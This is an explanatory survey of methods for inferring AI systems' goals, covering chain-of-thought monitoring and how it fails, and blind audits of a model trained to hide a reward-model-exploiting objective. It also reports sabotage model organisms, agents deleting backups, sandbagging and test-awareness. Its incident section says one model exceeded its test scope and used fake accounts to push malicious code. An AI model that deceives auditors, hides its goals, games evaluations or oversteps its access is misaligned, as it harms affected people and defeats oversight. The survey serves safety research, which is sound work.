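Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing a better noise model is not enough to solve the problem of repeated errors. They divide an agent into a reward, which defines its goal, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the behaviour. For every possible reward, some planner would produce that same behaviour, so observation alone cannot rule out any reward. To prove this, it is enough to consider a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward it is given.

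For an agent that generally leaves a firm's data alone but has deleted the backups, the possible pairs include these:

- It wants to protect the data but misjudges which files are spare.
- It wants free space and plans well, and most of the data was never worth deleting for the space.
- It wants to destroy the data but plans so badly that it usually protects it.

Most people would dismiss the would-be destroyer as far-fetched. An obvious justification is Occam's razor, the principle that simpler accounts deserve more trust. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the principle does not help here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and reason as follows:

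1. Applying the planner to the reward yields the behaviour. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are hardly longer than that description. In one, the agent wants nothing, and its planner outputs the behaviour regardless. In another, the agent is perfectly rational and its only wish is to do exactly what it does.
3. A sensible pair has to be longer, because it must specify how the agent goes wrong. For a person, that would include how far an irrelevant number sways the price they will pay for something, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
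4. Anyone who prefers the shortest program will therefore end up with an absurd pair.

For every sensible pair of goal and planning method, there is another in which the agent has the opposite goal but plans as if it had the original one. Describing this second pair takes only a few more symbols, so we cannot use simplicity to tell even whether the agent wants an outcome or wants to avoid it.

Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is very short. But such a language would have the answer built into it. Their proofs about absurd and reversed pairs hold for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that sensible pairs are longer is only a conjecture, which they support by citing the number of known human biases and how much people disagree about what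 is rational.

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and want researchers to identify a minimal set and build it into their methods. On this view, it may still be possible to infer goals despite the result, but an investigator who reports a goal has made assumptions about how well the agent plans, and should state them.

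The ambiguity may not matter to someone who only wants to predict an agent as it stands. The argument assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so all the compatible pairs give the same predictions. Those predictions differ once somebody changes the agent. With a better planner, an agent that wants to protect data makes fewer mistakes, while one that wants free space finds more to delete. A developer about to release a more capable version therefore needs to know which goal the agent has.

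Investigators can also learn more about a machine's planner than about a person's. They can ask the storage agent, in a separate test, which folders exist in only one copy. If it nearly always answers correctly, bad judgement becomes a less plausible explanation for the deletion. The theorem still holds, because investigators are assuming that the agent used the same ability in both settings. But because this assumption is stated, others can dispute and test it.

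### The intention quotient

Instead of searching through every possible goal, an investigator can name one outcome and ask how far the system's behaviour favoured it. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, do this with a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Software then computes three probabilities of reaching the outcome: P under the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions), and the lowest and highest that any policy could achieve. The intention quotient is

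(P − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The score is 1 if the agent did as much as possible to bring about the outcome and 0 if it did as much as possible to avoid it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the gap between the lowest and highest probabilities of the outcome that the agent could have achieved the "scope of agency", which measures how much influence the agent had.

In an invented case, an agent frees storage space in a way that could lose a firm its only backups. The chance of this loss is 0.1 with the most careful method, 0.7 with the most destructive, and 0.6 with the agent's. The agent's method is 0.5 above the minimum in a range of 0.6, so the quotient is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Since the quotient is high and the range is wide, the agent could easily have made the loss much less likely.

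If the disk is failing, the firm will probably lose the backups whatever the agent does. The lowest probability of loss is now 0.58, the highest is 0.61 and the agent's is 0.60, so the quotient is 0.02/0.03, or 0.67. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the agent could have changed the probability by at most 0.03. If the estimate of 0.60 is wrong by 0.01, the true quotient is either 0.33 or 1. With the healthy disk, the same error would move the quotient only to 0.82 or 0.85.

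An incident usually contains many such moments, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, weighting each by its range. If the two invented cases were consecutive moments in one incident, the average would be (0.5 + 0.02)/(0.6 + 0.03), or 0.83 again, because the failing disk's small range gives it little weight.

### A staged collision

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated street with a crosswalk. A parked truck blocks the view, the road is slippery, and a car hits a crossing pedestrian. They decided in advance that an average quotient of at least 0.75 would be evidence of intent and one of at most 0.25 evidence against it, provided the average range was at least 0.5. For the collision as it happened, the quotient was 0.73 and the range only 0.18. Even a very good driver could have done little in those conditions, so the method gave no verdict.

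It then generated counterfactual scenarios that varied the position and slipperiness of the slick stretch, the pedestrian's readiness to step in front of a car, and whether the truck was there. Scenarios with a clear view and a dry road are more informative because the driver has far more control over what happens. With 20 counterfactual scenarios added, the average quotient was 0.84 and the average range reached 0.50, which counted as evidence that the car had meant to hit the pedestrian.

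They also compared three drivers. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, describes how each was designed:

| Driver's design | Scenarios examined | Quotient | Average range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

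The method identified the hostile and cautious drivers correctly. It reached its limit of 100 scenarios without a verdict on the driver that ignored the pedestrian. This is reasonable because that driver was trying neither to hit anyone nor to avoid hitting them. Cano Córdoba thinks negligence and recklessness would produce middling quotients.

This is more a demonstration than a validation. The researchers wrote the hostile driver and the collision by hand, and the thesis calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices". Nobody has yet compared the verdicts with human observers' judgements. The procedure also keeps adding scenarios until it reaches a verdict or a set limit, and the verdict on the hostile driver came just as the average range reached 0.50. In a real inquiry, it would be better to choose all the scenarios beforehand, so that nobody could accuse the investigator of stopping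 at a convenient point.

The result also depends on which policies are compared. A car that never moves never hits anyone, so including it would reduce the lowest probability of hitting someone and make ordinary drivers look worse. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. This is sensible, but a lawyer for either side could argue for a different distance.

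A more basic limitation is that the quotient does not account for what the agent believed. Cano Córdoba imagines a car whose camera confuses the numbers 30 and 80 on speed-limit signs. It accelerates to 80 in a 30 zone and so appears to be speeding deliberately, but only where the limit is low. Cano Córdoba defends this verdict because, for other road users, such a systematic flaw is equivalent to intentional speeding. The verdict may be good enough for deciding whether to take the car off the road, but not for repairing it, because the fault is in how the car reads signs and not in its goal. Similarly, an agent that deleted a firm's backups because it mistook them for spare copies could get a high quotient for losing data.

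The quotient also does not distinguish a goal from a side effect. An agent that switches off car-park lights to save money and one that does so to blind the cameras both maximise the probability that the cameras are blinded, so both score 1. Guaranteeing the saving whether or not the lights are off would tell them apart, because only the second agent would still have a reason to switch them off, but the quotient does not include this test.

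### Goal-directedness as better prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's idea that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is how much a supposed goal improves prediction over random guessing.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, which moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To test whether the mouse wants cheese, they consider noisily rational mice that want it, with every possible value of β, and choose the one that best predicts the real mouse. Apart from the value of β, these model mice are as random as possible, which keeps other assumptions to a minimum and gives the measure its name. The score is the average, over the mouse's moves, of

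ln(probability the best model gave to the move) − ln(1 / number of possible moves)

The best model also gives the mouse an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, while guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

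Doubling the value of the cheese does not change the score, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. However, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because "it is trying to avoid cheese" predicts its moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. This would remove the mirror images that trouble Armstrong and Mindermann, but only by assuming that agents do not consistently defeat their own aims. Few people would object to that assumption, but it cannot be derived from observation.

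If nobody knows a system's goal, a program can search many candidates for the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent had to reach a corner while avoiding a cliff. They scored goals by how well they predicted the agent's moves, and the score fell towards zero as they made those moves more random. They then used agents that chose optimally and enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of goal-directed behaviour. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agents went to the nearest target squares and so behaved as if only those squares were the target. An investigator who trusted the search would have reported a narrower goal than the real one.

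The measure also does not reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate result, its score for the intermediate result is at least as high as its score for the outcome. For example, if the storage agent can keep the firm's work going only by freeing space, it will score at least as high for freeing space as for keeping the work going, even if freeing space is only a means.

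Another difficulty is choosing which outcomes to consider. Any system that always responds to a situation in the same way is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. If the investigator leaves out the outcome that the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence that a chosen set of outcomes provides, and do not take a low score as proof that the system has no goal.

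### Tests on language-model agents

An agent may miss a goal because it isn't trying or because it can't do any better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring ability first. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result the agent's abilities allow − random result)

This has the same form as the intention quotient, except that the agent's own abilities set the upper limit. Suppose random choices produce a tower of blocks 15 cm high, and the agent's abilities should allow 18 cm. If the agent builds a 16.5 cm tower, it scores 0.5. If the upper limit were instead the 19 cm that a perfect builder could reach, the score would be 0.375, which would mix lack of skill with lack of effort.

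In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were inaccurate, so a careful builder would take several and average them. The researchers also had the model only estimate the height of one block, to find out how well it could measure. They then simulated the towers it would have built with estimates of that quality.

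All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and went ahead with a poor tower. Conversation length did not explain the drop. The models' ranking was similar across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the agents of late 2026, but the method could be applied to them.

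Everitt and colleagues point out that they measure effort only towards the goal stated in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and a model with such a goal might measure each block only once. A low score therefore shows that a model did not fully pursue the stated goal, but not what it pursued instead. The approach also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that deliberately did badly on the small tasks would look less able and, as a result, more committed to the stated goal.

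*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports grid-world experiments that show how little counting an agent's actions reveals about its goal. When the grid contained a key but no door, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs. It may have valued the key for itself, thought the key might be needed later, or passed over it on a poor route. Aimless wandering is a weak explanation, because 75% of suboptimal moves went towards the key. But an agent that valued keys and one that wrongly expected a door could produce the same two percentages. Telling the agent that no door exists would help to distinguish them, because only an agent that expected a door would have a reason to stop picking up the key.

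Mirroring or rotating the grid made no significant difference to the agent's performance. This supports the view that the stated goal, rather than a habit such as drifting to the right, guided its moves.

Counts of misbehaviour in commercial models have the same limitation as the 17%. OpenAI's flags for serious misbehaviour dropped between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which could have happened because the newer model had different aims, understood its instructions better, or made fewer factual mistakes. A customer can reasonably prefer the model with the lower rate, but an investigator examining one incident learns from the rate only how common such incidents are.

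The intentionality score that Chiappetta and Mahari proposed in 2026 also does not identify a system's purpose. They would test a system with planning problems, tasks that use several tools, and interruptions that show whether it keeps to a plan. Systems with higher scores would receive more supervision. They estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts would score about 3.0 out of 4. An assistant that worked just as persistently for the other party to the contract would get the same score.

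### Defending the assumptions

Each method needs something that the record of behaviour does not contain. An investigator can often find support for it elsewhere:

| Method | What it assumes | What could support the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The agent chooses well, or errs in a known way | Separate tests of its abilities and typical errors |
| Intention quotient | The model of the world is accurate, the comparison is fair, and the agent was not mistaken about the facts | Comparing the model with real events; agreeing on the comparison policies in advance; logs of what the agent perceived |
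| Maximum-entropy goal-directedness | The list of outcomes includes the real goal, and the test conditions are typical | Trying several lists; repeating the test in changed conditions |
| Everitt and colleagues' score | The agent tries on the small tasks and knows how to combine them | Dividing the task in several ways; checking that its stated plan is sound |
| Chiappetta and Mahari's score | Human raters agree, and the system behaves in tests as it does in use | Measuring agreement between raters; comparing tests with logs from real use |

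It also helps to test a method on systems whose goals are already known. Hand-written agents, like the hostile driver, are better for this than trained ones, because a trained agent's goal can differ from its reward, as the CoinRun agent's did. But hand-written agents are much simpler than a language model, so success with them is only a minimum requirement.

For the deleted backups, the investigator would first write down the candidate goals, before looking at any results, and then find situations in which those goals would lead to different actions. One such situation is a choice between deleting a large folder in daily use and a small one that nobody needs. If the agent repeatedly deletes the large folder, and a separate test shows that it can tell which folders are in use, a goal of freeing space becomes much more likely.

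If the agent deletes the small folder, the question of the backups remains open. Suppose the agent, when asked directly, correctly identifies the backups as the only copy in 19 of 20 trials, yet deletes them in 16 of 20 ordinary clean-ups. It can evidently recognise them, but it may never have checked during the clean-ups, just as the block-building models did not fully use an ability they had in a larger task. A rerun with the backups labelled as the only copy would show whether that explains the deletions.

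## Reading a system's goal from its reasoning, its self-reports and its internals

If the storage agent can recognise the only copy of a file but still deletes it during clean-ups, its behaviour alone may not show what it was trying to do. The reasoning that many agents write out before they issue a command might help. A line such as "these look like duplicates of the archive" would point to a mistake about the facts. An investigator can also ask the agent afterwards why it deleted the file, or examine its network's activity during the decision. This evidence is closer to the decision than a list of deleted files, but an investigator who takes it at face value can still infer the wrong goal.

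### Why written reasoning can reveal a plan

A language model produces text one small piece at a time and computes each piece in a single pass through its layers. It can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, so on a long problem it writes down intermediate results and reads them back in later passes, much as a person does long division on paper. Researchers call this text the chain of thought.

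*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) starts from an argument in earlier research that on a hard enough task, a model's written reasoning becomes a necessary part of its computation. A model that needs many steps to work out how to do something harmful would then have to write those steps where a monitor, either a person or another model, can read them. In the paper's example, a model writes that it wants full control of a user's computer and will lie to get it.

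*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies already monitor models' chains of thought, and that one group of researchers found this reliably caught advanced models cheating on coding tasks. Results were mixed for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

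Written reasoning is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning and compare it with the text, so Emmons and colleagues measured legibility and coverage instead. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. A second language model graded both from 0 to 4. To check the grader, the researchers deleted steps from good reasoning or scrambled its wording, and the scores fell as they should.

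They then graded five models from 2025 on difficult exams and puzzles, counting only correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.8% for legibility and 99.4% for coverage, and even the lowest scorer, Qwen3 235B, scored 97.3% and 95.3%. But DeepSeek-R1 sometimes left out most of the calculations its answer required, so it had either done them without writing them down or guessed correctly.

Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a measure of how readable models are by default, and recommend separate stress tests for models that try to evade a monitor. Coverage can also miss an influence that the text leaves out, because the text may still contain a complete argument for the answer. For example, a loan officer who turns down an applicant out of dislike can still write a refusal that follows from the file.

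### Influences that go unmentioned

Researchers often test for such omissions with a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again after adding, for example, that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which researchers choose the hinted option at random from those the model did not pick the first time. If the model switches to C, the hint is the likely cause, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

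*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 hint study by Anthropic researchers, found that models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they reach their answers. Bürger and colleagues describe a prominent line of research in which a hint or bias strongly influenced the answer but rarely appeared in the reasoning. Models trained to reason at length may disclose such influences more often. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three of them were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but the researchers used only hints that tested whether a model would defer to someone's opinion.

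*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, so a missing hint is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks. Searching the text for the hint's wording can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. If a question is easy enough for the model to answer without writing out its reasoning, the text may be a rationalisation of an answer it had already computed. Some researchers therefore expected the omissions to disappear on problems that a model cannot solve without writing out its reasoning.

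Bürger and colleagues tested that expectation. In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and personal details, and has to diagnose a thyroid disease. They ran each case many times with a detail such as the patient's sex in the record, and many times without it, and calculated

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is how often the model gives the right diagnosis with the detail, and p₀ is how often it does so without it. Suppose these are 50% and 40%. The detail must then account for at least 10 of the 50 percentage points, so R is 0.2, meaning that at least a fifth of the right diagnoses depended on the detail. If the reasoning acknowledges the influence in 2% of the right diagnoses, the model's monitorability score is 0.02/0.2, or 0.1. A score of 1 means the reasoning acknowledges the influence at least as often as it must have occurred.

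To exclude rationalisation, they also made the model answer without reasoning. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it. Among right diagnoses that passed this test, the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% and a clinical detail at least 24%. The reasoning almost never acknowledged either influence.

A model can need written reasoning to reach an answer without needing it for every part of that answer. It might need several written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then account for the patient's age in a single pass without mentioning it in the text. Bürger and colleagues also found omissions in a stricter test, where the model could not handle the detail separately from the written reasoning. They expect monitoring to work when a factor needs many consecutive passes devoted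 mainly to it and training has not pushed the model to hide or garble its reasoning.

If they are right, written reasoning is better evidence of a plan than of a preference. A storage agent that intended to delete the backups and disguise the loss would have a lot to work out, and some of that would probably appear in the log. But a tendency to favour large folders could affect its choice in a single forward pass. The written reasoning might then contain a sensible argument about unused files and no mention of size, without any deceit. The diagnostic models did not mention that they had considered a patient's sex, though it is ordinary medical evidence and they had no apparent reason to hide it.

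These experiments used four open models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families on harmless tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about the largest commercial agents. The percentages also summarize many runs, and Bürger and colleagues stress that their method cannot show whether a detail influenced one particular answer, which is usually what an incident investigator wants to know.

### A reason before the act and a reason after it

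Investigators can test whether a written reason had any effect by changing it. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same regardless of the text, the text probably had little effect on it.

An investigator could run the same test on the deleted backups. Suppose the agent wrote that the folder duplicated the archive, and then deleted it. The investigator could restore the system to that moment, change the sentence to say that the folder is the only copy, and let the agent continue. If the agent deletes the folder in 16 of 20 runs with the original sentence and in 2 of 20 with the new one, the belief about duplicates affected the choice. If it deletes the folder just as often with either sentence, something else led to the deletion. The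 new sentence has to read like something the agent might have written, because otherwise the agent may react to the odd wording rather than the changed fact.

Investigators cannot test a reason that an agent gives after the event by changing the reason and seeing whether the action changes, because the action has already happened. The PocketOS agent, for example, said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, but it said this after the command had run. The agent also has the log when it answers, and can use it to construct a plausible explanation. Investigators could find out how much the agent's explanation adds by showing the log to an unrelated model and asking it why the agent acted. If both give the same account, the agent's explanation contains nothing that an outsider could not have inferred from the log.

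A model can also get its own workings wrong without lying. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59, though it had no obvious motive to mislead anyone.

### Self-reports from a model with a known goal

Researchers can check a model's statements about its goal only if they know the goal independently. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's output during training by imitating human ratings. A reward model can give high scores to bad output, so a language model with this goal will sometimes do things it has learned users dislike.

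The researchers gave the model the goal in two stages. They first wrote many fictional documents, such as research abstracts, company memos and blog posts, claiming that reward models have 52 strange preferences. One was for chocolate in recipes, even where it does not belong. Training on these documents taught the model about the preferences without rewarding it for satisfying them. The researchers then trained the model to satisfy 47 of the preferences and held back the other five.

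The model also began to satisfy the remaining five preferences, which it would have ignored if it had merely acquired 47 habits. In another test, Marks and colleagues gave it several news articles, one of which described a newly discovered preference of reward models, and asked about an unrelated article. The model sometimes followed the new preference in its answer. It did so more often when the article attributed the preference to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians, which suggests that it was not just copying whatever it had read. The original Haiku showed almost no such difference.

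This is strong evidence of a general goal, but it is still an inference from behaviour. Marks and colleagues define a model's objective as something it consistently acts as if it is pursuing, including in situations that were not in its training. Under this definition, the model can also have other objectives, even conflicting ones. They had an advantage over ordinary investigators because they controlled the training and could design tests around the goal they had tried to instil.

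The model sometimes acknowledged the goal when asked to explain its behaviour. Marks and colleagues then added training that rewarded it for not doing so, including under hostile questioning, and it generally stopped. Its behaviour still served the same goal, so its answers had changed because it was trained on what to say. A developer who penalises embarrassing admissions could have the same effect by accident. After such training, a model's denial is very weak evidence that it lacks the goal.

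Less direct questions revealed more. When asked to rate its own sycophancy (its tendency to flatter or please) from 1 to 10, the model gave an average of 8.5. It could also describe the fictional Oxford study that had supposedly discovered the preferences, and list all 52, when asked about the study. The list is more useful than the rating because investigators could compare it with the model's behaviour. The rating is hard to interpret by itself, because a model might have learned from its training text that chatbots are sycophantic, and would then give itself a high rating whatever its own goal was. A minimum check would be to ask the original Haiku for the same rating.

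Investigators can therefore use self-reports as leads. If the storage agent says it was trying to reduce disk usage, they should test whether it deletes large folders that people need. They should run the same test if the agent denies having that goal.

### Four teams look for a hidden goal

Marks and colleagues also ran a blind audit, giving their model to four teams who knew nothing about its goal or how the researchers had instilled it. The teams had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and list as many related behaviours as they could. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the preferences of reward models and identify more than 90% of them.

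| Team | Access | Working time until the key discovery | Total researcher hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, interpretability tools | 1.5 hours | 1.5 | Found the goal |
| 2 | Weights, training data, interpretability tools | 11 hours | 31 | Found the goal |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 hours | 10 | Found the goal |
| 4 | Could only send the model prompts | More than 14 hours | More than 70 | Did not find it |

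The sparse autoencoder was the interpretability tool that mattered. It produces features that people can label, like those in circuit analysis. Team 1's only researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One feature responded to text about reward models' preferences. The training examples that activated it included the fictional documents, which made up only one in 10,000 documents in the main collection.

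Team 3 questioned the model instead. It wrote the opening of what looked like the model's private notes, let the model continue, and repeated this hundreds of times. The continuations kept mentioning reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the training data for those words, but by luck it found the documents slightly earlier, when it searched for an invented name that kept turning up.

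Team 4 noticed the high sycophancy rating but identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It could not rule out that somebody had trained the model on each odd habit separately, whereas a team with the training data could see that nobody had.

The audit is often better evidence for the value of access to training data than for the value of reading goals from internals. All three successful teams finished by finding the documents, and the internal features mainly helped locate them. Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, could have reproduced Team 1's result, though the features outperformed that search in other cases.

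There may also be no such documents to find. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level because of where its developers had placed the coin, and nothing in its training data stated that goal in words. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the explicit documents may have made their audit unrealistically easy, while training the model to keep its goal secret may have made it unrealistically hard. Only four teams took part, too few for any percentage to mean much. They differed in size and skill, and only Team 4 was made up of people from outside Anthropic, which may partly explain its failure.

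### Later audits

Human auditors can play each such game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that this makes it hard to repeat a game or compare methods, and that expert auditors are scarce. AI agents can audit instead, since each run starts with no memory of the last. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) publicly released a model with the same kind of hidden goal, and its training data, so that people outside Anthropic can try their own methods on it.

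Tools that read a model's internals can help auditing agents, but in tests so far an agent did best with tools that used other models to generate many varied prompts for questioning it. Models that developers had taught a hidden behaviour through documents were much easier to audit than models taught through demonstrations, which supports the suspicion that the original audit was fairly easy.

For another blind audit, Anthropic has trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. They generally misbehave only when Anthropic's staff use them, so an auditor who tests one as an ordinary customer might see nothing wrong. However, Anthropic did not train them to hide the sabotage or evade the audit, so catching them would not show that auditors could catch a model that does either.

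In all these games somebody knows the right answer, which is an advantage over auditing a commercial model. If an audit of a commercial model finds no unwanted goal, there may be none, or the auditors may have missed it.

### Reading beliefs and desires from a network

The feature that led Team 1 to the documents showed that the model was processing the topic of reward models, but not what its attitude to them was. The same feature might be active in a model whose goal is to exploit reward models, one that avoids exploiting them, and one that is summarising an article about them.

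The philosopher Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should try to recover the attitude as well. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "another copy of this folder exists". A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or thinking it 70% likely. People explain each other mainly in these terms, and Chalmers expects them to explain AI systems the same way. He calls interpreting a system's mechanisms and behaviour through such attitudes "propositional interpretability".

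One of the central challenges he sets is "thought logging", which means building systems that record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. For the deleted backups, a thought log might read:

- Believes, with 95% confidence, that another copy of the folder exists
- Wants to follow the employee's request
- Wants to keep the firm's data recoverable

This would show that the deletion was a factual mistake, whereas a log that recorded only a desire for free space would suggest that the problem came from the training. An ordinary log of commands and network activity could have the same format, and even be complete, yet contain neither explanation.

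To produce a thought log, researchers need to know what makes an internal state a belief about one thing rather than another. Philosophers call a theory of this kind a psychosemantics. Suppose researchers find a feature in the storage agent that is active when it examines the backups. During training, the feature was active on folders that had spare copies, and nearly all of those folders also had names similar to another folder's. The backups have a name similar to another folder's but no spare copy. Does the feature mean "there is a spare copy" or "there is a similar name"?

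Theories differ on what the feature means. If a state means whatever reliably sets it off, the feature probably means "similar name", and the agent was right about the backups. If a state means whatever it developed to detect, the feature may mean "spare copy", because being a spare copy was what made a file safe to delete in training. In that case, the agent had a false belief. On a third approach, close to Dennett's, the right answer is whichever attribution makes the best sense of everything the agent does. Further experiments can establish exactly what activates the feature and how it affects later choices, but they can't show which theory is right, because the theories differ on what those results mean.

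Desires are probably harder to read than beliefs. Researchers can tell an agent that a folder has a second copy, then that it has none, and look for internal activity that changes accordingly. They have no equally simple way to switch a desire on and off. They can strengthen a feature that they suspect represents the desire for free space and see whether the agent starts choosing larger folders, but it might do so because the feature makes it overestimate how much space the firm needs, which would be a change in belief.

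Chalmers examines what philosophical methods of interpretation and existing tools such as sparse autoencoders, probes and written reasoning could each contribute. For many decisions, an auditor needs to know only that a feature predicts and controls a particular kind of deletion, and does not need a finished theory of meaning. But an auditor who writes that the agent "believed" or "wanted" something is making a stronger claim, and should explain why the evidence supports that word.

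### When better behaviour has two explanations

A recent incident shows that this evidence is far from settling real disputes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

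Anthropic had already disclosed three incidents in which its models, through a misconfigured test environment, reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these events and the AISI incident partly to poor operational security. It also faults the models for "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that the company had blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but whether their goals were at fault depends on why they continued once they had access.

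"Motivated reasoning" is an interpretation. It implies that the model favoured a conclusion because it suited the task, and written reasoning alone is poor evidence for this. A model might argue that a real website is part of the exercise because it has misjudged its surroundings or because that conclusion lets it continue, and the text could be the same either way. Investigators could distinguish these explanations by making it obvious that the website is real and rerunning the test, as with the labelled backups.

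Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. The difference matters to a customer because better training should carry over to ordinary use, while good behaviour under observation may not. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) compares the problem to *King Lear*, in which the king divides his kingdom according to how much his daughters love him, and they know he is judging them.

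Internal evidence could help evaluate the training explanation. If researchers found features that track whether a situation looks like a test, they could suppress those features and see whether the newer models still behaved well. If the aggressive behaviour returned, that would count against the training explanation. Continued good behaviour would be less conclusive, because a model may have other ways to recognise a test.

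### How much a clean result rules out

The value of an audit that finds nothing depends on how likely it was to find something. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a dangerous unwanted goal, and d the probability that the audit would detect one. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that remains after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 10% probability, before an audit, that a system has a particular goal. If the audit would detect that goal 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2%. If it would detect the goal only 30% of the time, the probability falls to about 7%. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the detection rate for a commercial model. Audit games measure it for goals that researchers chose and instilled, which may be easier or harder to find than goals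 that arise by accident.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether AI systems would try to weaken human control or take over as they grow more powerful. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's aims or taught it to do well on the tests. She also finds companies' safety claims too general to verify or disprove.

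Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, makes an unusually detailed attempt at such a claim. "Misalignment" in the report covers models whose goals or conduct depart from what Anthropic wants. The report argues that severe misalignment which is present in most contexts, and which Anthropic has not noticed, is "very unlikely". It gives four grounds:

- experience with earlier Anthropic models
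- experience with training processes that people had deliberately designed to produce misalignment
- the particular way in which Anthropic trained the current models
- the results of its alignment assessment

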